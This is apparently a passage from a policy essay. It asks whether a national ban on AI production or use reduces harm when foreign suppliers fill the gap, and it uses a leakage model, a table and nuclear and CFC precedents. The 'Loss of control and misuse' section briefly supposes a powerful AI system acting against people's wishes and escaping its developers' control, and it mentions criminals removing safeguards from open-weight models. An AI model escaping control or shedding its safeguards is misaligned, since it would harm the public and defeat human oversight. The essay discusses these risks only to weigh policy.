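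American opponents of AI restrictions tend to use their own country's nuclear history instead. In the Washington Examiner article *We've seen the data center hysterics before* (2026), former White House official Alex Pfeiffer notes that American utilities ordered more than 40 reactors in 1974 but placed no new orders for three decades after 1978. When the country tried again, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, its suppliers and skilled workers had dispersed, and the project ran years late. China has 61 reactors running and 39 under construction. Pfeiffer expects a moratorium on data centres to become permanent in the same way.

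The nuclear history is poor evidence for that prediction. By Pfeiffer's own dates, the orders stopped before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, and Congress never banned new reactors. Slower growth in electricity demand and high interest rates had already made them a bad investment. Still, any long pause risks a loss of skills, which Germany's reactor industry has also suffered.

None of these writers compares importing nuclear electricity with importing AI services, and nobody else appears to have done so in print. Harrison comes closest, mentioning in passing that Italy produces no nuclear power but buys it from its neighbours. A reader replied that Europe imports genetically modified crops while growing hardly any. The argument and model below are therefore a reconstruction, with no published version to check them against.

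### The argument from leakage

People who think a national ban is pointless usually say that other countries would carry on. Spelled out, their argument is roughly this:

1. If a state bans a class of AI, its people can still get the service from abroad.
2. Foreign production rises to replace the home production that the ban ended.
3. The harm is the same wherever production happens.
4. So the ban removes no harm.

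Under a pure production ban, people can keep using the service. Google Books shows how easily this happens with a digital product. Google scanned the books in the United States, where courts accepted the copying as fair use, and Europeans could then search the scanned text. As Lancieri and colleagues explain, European copyright law didn't apply to the scanning because it took place outside Europe. An AI company could likewise train a model in a permissive country and sell access to it in a strict one.

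A state can close this route by banning use, which makes the customer liable, or by extending its rules to what companies do abroad. For example, after a court ruled that Microsoft didn't have to hand over emails stored in Europe, the US Congress passed the 2018 CLOUD Act, which obliges American companies to produce data wherever they keep it.

Customers may also avoid foreign services that are legal. *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), an essay by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, recounts that for centuries people in England built no mechanised sawmills because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them. A cautious bank might likewise avoid foreign AI services because it wrongly believes a ban covers them. Leakage also depends on some foreign company having an equivalent service to sell, and if the United States banned the most capable models, none would have one for some months.

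Most versions of the leakage argument count foreign production that would happen even without a ban. The Washington Examiner's *Leave your AI panic next to yesterday’s nuclear power opposition* objects that an American moratorium on data centres "would do nothing to stop the advancement of AI in China", because the United States "cannot declare a global timeout". That is probably true, but Chinese laboratories are advancing anyway, and leakage includes only the production that a ban adds. The critics would have to show that Chinese laboratories would train more models, or run more copies of them, than if the American data centres had gone ahead. An opinion piece on ArcaMax, a syndication site, concedes that AI construction in the United States would continue under a moratorium at a "slower, more expensive rate". A moratorium would therefore slow AI construction overall unless foreign builders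 made up the entire difference.

Still, other countries' existing plans can defeat a ban without any leakage. Suppose two companies in different countries are each about to publish a model that explains how to make a nerve agent. One state stops its own company, and the other company publishes as planned. The leakage rate is zero, but anyone who wants to make the nerve agent can still get the instructions, because one source is enough. Reactor accidents are different because each reactor adds its own risk, so closing some of them helps even if the rest keep running.

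Some harms are the same wherever the activity takes place, while others shrink or grow when it moves abroad. A distant reactor is less dangerous than a near one, but a foreign AI developer with poor security may be more dangerous than the domestic developer it replaces.

### A simple model of what a ban removes

Suppose home production falls by D and imports replace a share L of that amount. Producing a unit does the home country harm h if it is made at home and f if it is made abroad. Using a unit does the home country harm u, wherever it was made.

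Before the ban, the D units cause harm of D·(h + u). Afterwards, imports of L·D cause harm of L·D·(f + u). The difference is the harm that the ban removes:

D·h − L·D·f + (1 − L)·D·u

The ban ends the hazard of home production, adds some hazard from foreign production, and reduces the harm from use only to the extent that people give up the service. The table sets D at 100, and its figures are illustrative except for 0.19, which is an empirical estimate of the leakage rate for German electricity up to 2017.

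| Case | h | f | u | L | Harm removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local hazard | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.19 | 98.1 |
| Worldwide hazard | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 10 |
| Worldwide hazard, less careful foreign producer | 1 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.9 | −8 |
| Harm from use, under a production ban | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 10 |
| Harm from use, under a well-enforced use ban | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 90 |

With the local hazard, the ban removes 100 units of harm, and the 19 units of imports bring back only 1.9. With the worldwide hazard, 90 units of imports bring back 90 units of harm. If foreign producers are a fifth more dangerous, the same imports bring back 108 units of harm, which is more than the ban removed, so the country would have been safer without it.

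When use itself does no harm, the ban breaks even at L = h/f. If foreign producers are 1.2 times as dangerous as home producers, the ban is harmful only when leakage exceeds 83 percent, and if they are twice as dangerous, the threshold is 50 percent. When foreign producers are no more dangerous, h/f is at least 1, so leakage can't make the ban harmful unless foreign production rises by more than home production falls. Anyone who expects a ban to backfire through leakage therefore has to show both that foreign developers are more dangerous and that leakage exceeds h/f.

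If using the AI also does harm, the case for a ban is somewhat stronger, because some customers always stop using it. The break-even leakage becomes (h + u)/(f + u), where u is the harm from use. With u = 1 and the careless foreign producer in the table, the ban does net harm only if leakage exceeds 91 percent, and the −8 becomes +2.

The model leaves out the benefits that customers lose and the effects of domestic substitutes. In Germany the main substitute was coal, which caused the most harm of anything in the phase-out. The substitutes for a banned AI model would be smaller models and human workers. These are unlikely to do as much damage as coal smoke, though patients could be harmed if a hospital lost a good diagnostic tool.

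The formula also assumes that every imported unit is newly produced. If foreign suppliers divert what they would have produced anyway, as French reactors mostly did, the term with f disappears, but the harm from using the imports remains.

### Loss of control and misuse

Supporters of a ban on superintelligence mainly fear that a powerful enough system could act against people's wishes and be impossible to stop. Such a system could do damage through computer networks, so a German ban wouldn't protect Germans from one that escaped its developers' control in Texas or Shenzhen. In the model, f is about equal to h.

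The size of D then matters as much as leakage. Less than 2 percent of the world's AI computing capacity is in Germany, according to Fox, Privitera and Schnitzer. If the hazard were proportional to computing capacity, even a German ban with no leakage would remove less than 2 percent of it. An American ban would remove far more, even with substantial leakage.

Adding up harm unit by unit is a crude way to assess the risk of a catastrophe, so this example uses probabilities instead. Suppose five companies are working on a dangerous kind of system, and each has an independent 2 percent chance per year of losing control of it. The chance that at least one loses control in a given year is 9.6 percent. Stopping one company lowers this to 7.8 percent. But if the other four take over its customers, hurry to expand, and become modestly less careful, so that each runs a 2.5 percent risk, the total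 returns to 9.6 percent and the whole benefit is lost.

Maas's essay in Verfassungsblog describes the common worry that restraint would "just yield the field to other, less scrupulous AI developers". Whether this happens depends on which country imposes the ban. If Denmark banned companies from running American models on Danish soil, and Danes then used the same models from a data centre in Virginia, the developer and its safeguards would be the same. The worry makes more sense for an American ban, because the developers who took the lead would be different companies under a different government.

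Misuse, such as a criminal using a model to write malware, leaks even more easily. Criminals can choose their supplier, so the least careful foreign provider matters more than the average one. They can also download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. Banning a careful domestic provider may do nothing to stop them, because they weren't using it.

A national ban could achieve something if the domestic provider's model can do what no other model can. American officials evidently believed this of Fable 5 when they suspended it, though Anthropic replied, in effect, that the same harm could already come from other sources. Even a ban that delays criminals by only a few months can be worthwhile if software companies fix their products in that time.

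### Harm to users and workers

Some AI systems harm the people who use them or the people they assess. A chatbot might encourage a troubled teenager's delusions, or a lending program might refuse loans unfairly. This harm happens where the customer is. If nine in ten customers move to a foreign provider, a production ban removes at most a tenth of it. The ban could even make things worse, because people harmed by a foreign service may find it harder to sue or complain to a regulator. If that makes imported use a fifth more harmful, the ban increases the total harm.

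A ban on use does much better because it hardly depends on what other countries decide. A state that stops its employers from using software to infer workers' emotions protects those workers even if every neighbour allows the practice. Institutions are easier to police than individuals, so a use ban would probably protect loan applicants from AI used by lenders better than it would protect lonely teenagers who use AI themselves.

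Leakage also weakens the case for a ban based on job losses. *The Perils of Pausing AI*, a Washington Free Beacon article critical of the data centre bill, quotes Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, who want to stop a race over which country will be "the first to eliminate hundreds of millions of jobs". But if an insurer in Ohio replaces its claims clerks with an AI system, the clerks lose their jobs whether the model runs in Ohio or in Ireland. A halt to construction also takes work away from other people. According to Pfeiffer's article in the Washington Examiner, the electricians' union welcomes data centres for the jobs they bring.

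A use ban would protect the insurance clerks for a while. But their employer would have to compete with foreign insurers that use AI and charge less, and some of the work might go abroad with the customers. A ban therefore protects jobs best where foreigners can't compete for the work, as in a town hall or a primary school. For services that cross borders easily, a state would also have to restrict what its people buy from foreign companies that use AI, which is far harder to enforce.

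### Dependence and refusal to take part

If a government is worried about relying on foreign suppliers, a production ban makes the problem worse. In the model, home production adds no dependence, so h is zero, while every imported unit adds some. With f = 0.5 and 90 percent leakage, the ban removes −45, meaning it increases the harm. ATHENE, a German cybersecurity research centre, warns in its *Cybernation Deutschland KI Roadmap* that the country will depend on American and Chinese products until it develops its own leading models on infrastructure it controls. Fox and colleagues argue the same about computing capacity. Bratton's complaint about European dependence is sound on this point, regardless of the essay's coal figures, and the suspension of Fable 5 showed how quickly the service can stop.

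Dependence is a better argument for restricting foreign AI than for restricting AI at home. A state might, for example, let hospitals use only models that they can run on their own computers. That would be nearly the opposite of Germany's nuclear law. (People also worry that workers will lose skills by leaning on AI. For the model that is a harm from use, and it makes no difference which country the AI is in.)

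A state may also refuse to take part in something it thinks wrong, whatever others do. Leakage does little to weaken this reason. In a 1973 example by the philosopher Bernard Williams, an older colleague offers George, a chemist who can't find work, a job researching chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but the colleague points out that if he declines, the job will go to someone without scruples who will push the research faster. In the model's terms, leakage is 100 percent and f is greater than h, so George ought to accept. Williams thought this reasoning overlooks that people are responsible for what they do themselves in a way that they aren't for what others do.

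A government has a weaker claim to this attitude than George has, because it answers for its citizens' safety as well as its own conduct. Many citizens would resent a government that kept its conscience clean but left them in more danger. Refusal also commits a state to more than a production ban. If a state holds that building superintelligence is so wrong that no company may do it, it would be hypocritical to let its ministries subscribe to one abroad.

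### Could a leaky ban slow the frontier?

A defender of national bans can accept most of this and still argue that a ban in the leading country would slow the whole field. The frontier, meaning the level of the most capable models anywhere, would fall to the runner-up's level.

How long an American ban would delay AI progress depends on how far Chinese models are behind. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the gap at two to three months in 2026, down from an earlier estimate of 12 to 14, while Epoch AI's average since 2023 is seven. Suppose the gap is four months and both countries progress at the same speed. If American laboratories stopped today, Chinese laboratories would match the last American models in four months, and every later advance would arrive four months later than it would have without the ban. A capability that was two years away would take 28 months.

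The result is sensitive to what happens to the followers' speed:

- If Chinese laboratories had been learning from American models and slow to four-fifths of their former pace without them, the same capability takes 35 months, a delay of 11.
- If they gain the customers and researchers that American companies lost, and go a quarter faster, it takes a little over 22 months, which is sooner than without the ban.

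Nobody knows which is closer to the truth. Both effects would probably occur, and the balance might change as laid-off American researchers found new employers.

A delay also changes who leads, which many Americans consider reason enough to oppose one. ChinaTalk's *AI Race* argues that if China were first to develop AI that transforms its economy, the gap between the two economies could widen exponentially, and that the side with the economic and technological edge has usually won wars. Asia Society doubts that either side can win the race permanently, and notes that America's monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years. If that is right, a short American pause would be less disastrous than ChinaTalk fears. It would also slow frontier AI less than supporters hope, because rivals who can catch up quickly can also continue development without the United States.

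Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology executives and investors have promoted fear of Chinese dominance while opposing AI regulation. The investor Marc Andreessen called a Chinese victory "the single greatest risk of AI". Their financial interest doesn't make them wrong, but the argument about China is much stronger against a ban than against the lighter rules they also oppose, because a duty to report accidents reduces a company's lead very little.

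### Setting an example and negotiating a joint limit

A national ban might also persuade other countries to follow. Germany's exit is a discouraging precedent, because most of its neighbours have since moved toward nuclear power. The campaign against CFCs, the gases that damage the ozone layer, is a more hopeful one, which Harrison discusses in *Efficacy of AI Activism*. The United States banned them on its own in the late 1970s, and an international agreement to cut them followed in 1987. The harm was worldwide, with f equal to h, so a critic in 1978 could have made nearly the same leakage argument against the American ban.

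The American ban was easy, however, because it applied mainly to spray cans, for which manufacturers had cheap substitutes. World production was rising again by the mid-1980s because other uses kept growing. A company that wants the most capable AI model has no cheap substitute for it. Maas also found that states more readily gave up a technology unilaterally when it took a long time to develop and yielded nothing to sell along the way, when a single institution controlled the work, or when the public disliked it. He judged these conditions absent or weaker for AI.

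Many people who want a pause are asking for a joint one anyway. In Astral Codex Ten's satirical dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a supporter proposes that America offer China a mutual pause, while an opponent keeps attacking the idea of pausing alone. The supporter argues that China has more reason to accept because it is behind. American laboratories would keep working until there was a deal, so the plan would cause no leakage in the meantime.

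*Please Don't Win the AI Race* argues that the United States should go first, because credible American commitments would show that no American superintelligence is on the way and so remove China's reason to hurry. But a ban on companies wouldn't rule out secret government projects, and only inspections could reassure Chinese officials about those. If China did come to believe that America had stopped, it might stop too, or it might continue and take the lead.

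The dialogue's supporter overlooks one advantage of going first. A country that is behind may regard a joint pause as a trick to keep it behind. According to a study that Hatz reviews, the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance, and the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only once both superpowers were vulnerable. A leader that stops alone is hard to accuse of such a trick because it lets its rivals catch up, but it also gives up the lead it might have used in bargaining.

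Other writers think no agreement would hold. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, argues that China accepts the benefits of agreements while using its power to prevent their enforcement, whereas American courts would make American companies comply. If so, a joint limit would leak as a national ban would. Ferguson (2026), a historian worried about the race, likewise saw little sign in June of an arms control agreement on AI. China's record is a good reason to refuse any deal that relies on trust, but a weaker reason to refuse one under which inspectors count the chips in large data centres, because each side could then check whether the other was complying.

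A state could also pass a ban that takes effect only when named rivals adopt something similar, or one that lapses after 18 months if they don't. Either would limit what the state loses if rivals ignore its ban. But two countries with laws of the first kind could wait for each other indefinitely, and a rival facing the second kind might wait for it to lapse.

European states have little frontier development to offer in such a bargain, but their companies are important customers. Sigl-Glöckner and colleagues' estimate suggests that American AI companies need about two-thirds of their future revenue from outside the United States. If Europe stopped *using* a class of AI, those companies would have less money to train the next models, and foreign production would fall instead of rising. A European use ban could therefore slow frontier development more than a European production ban. But European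 companies would bear much of the cost, and investors have so far funded American laboratories through large losses.
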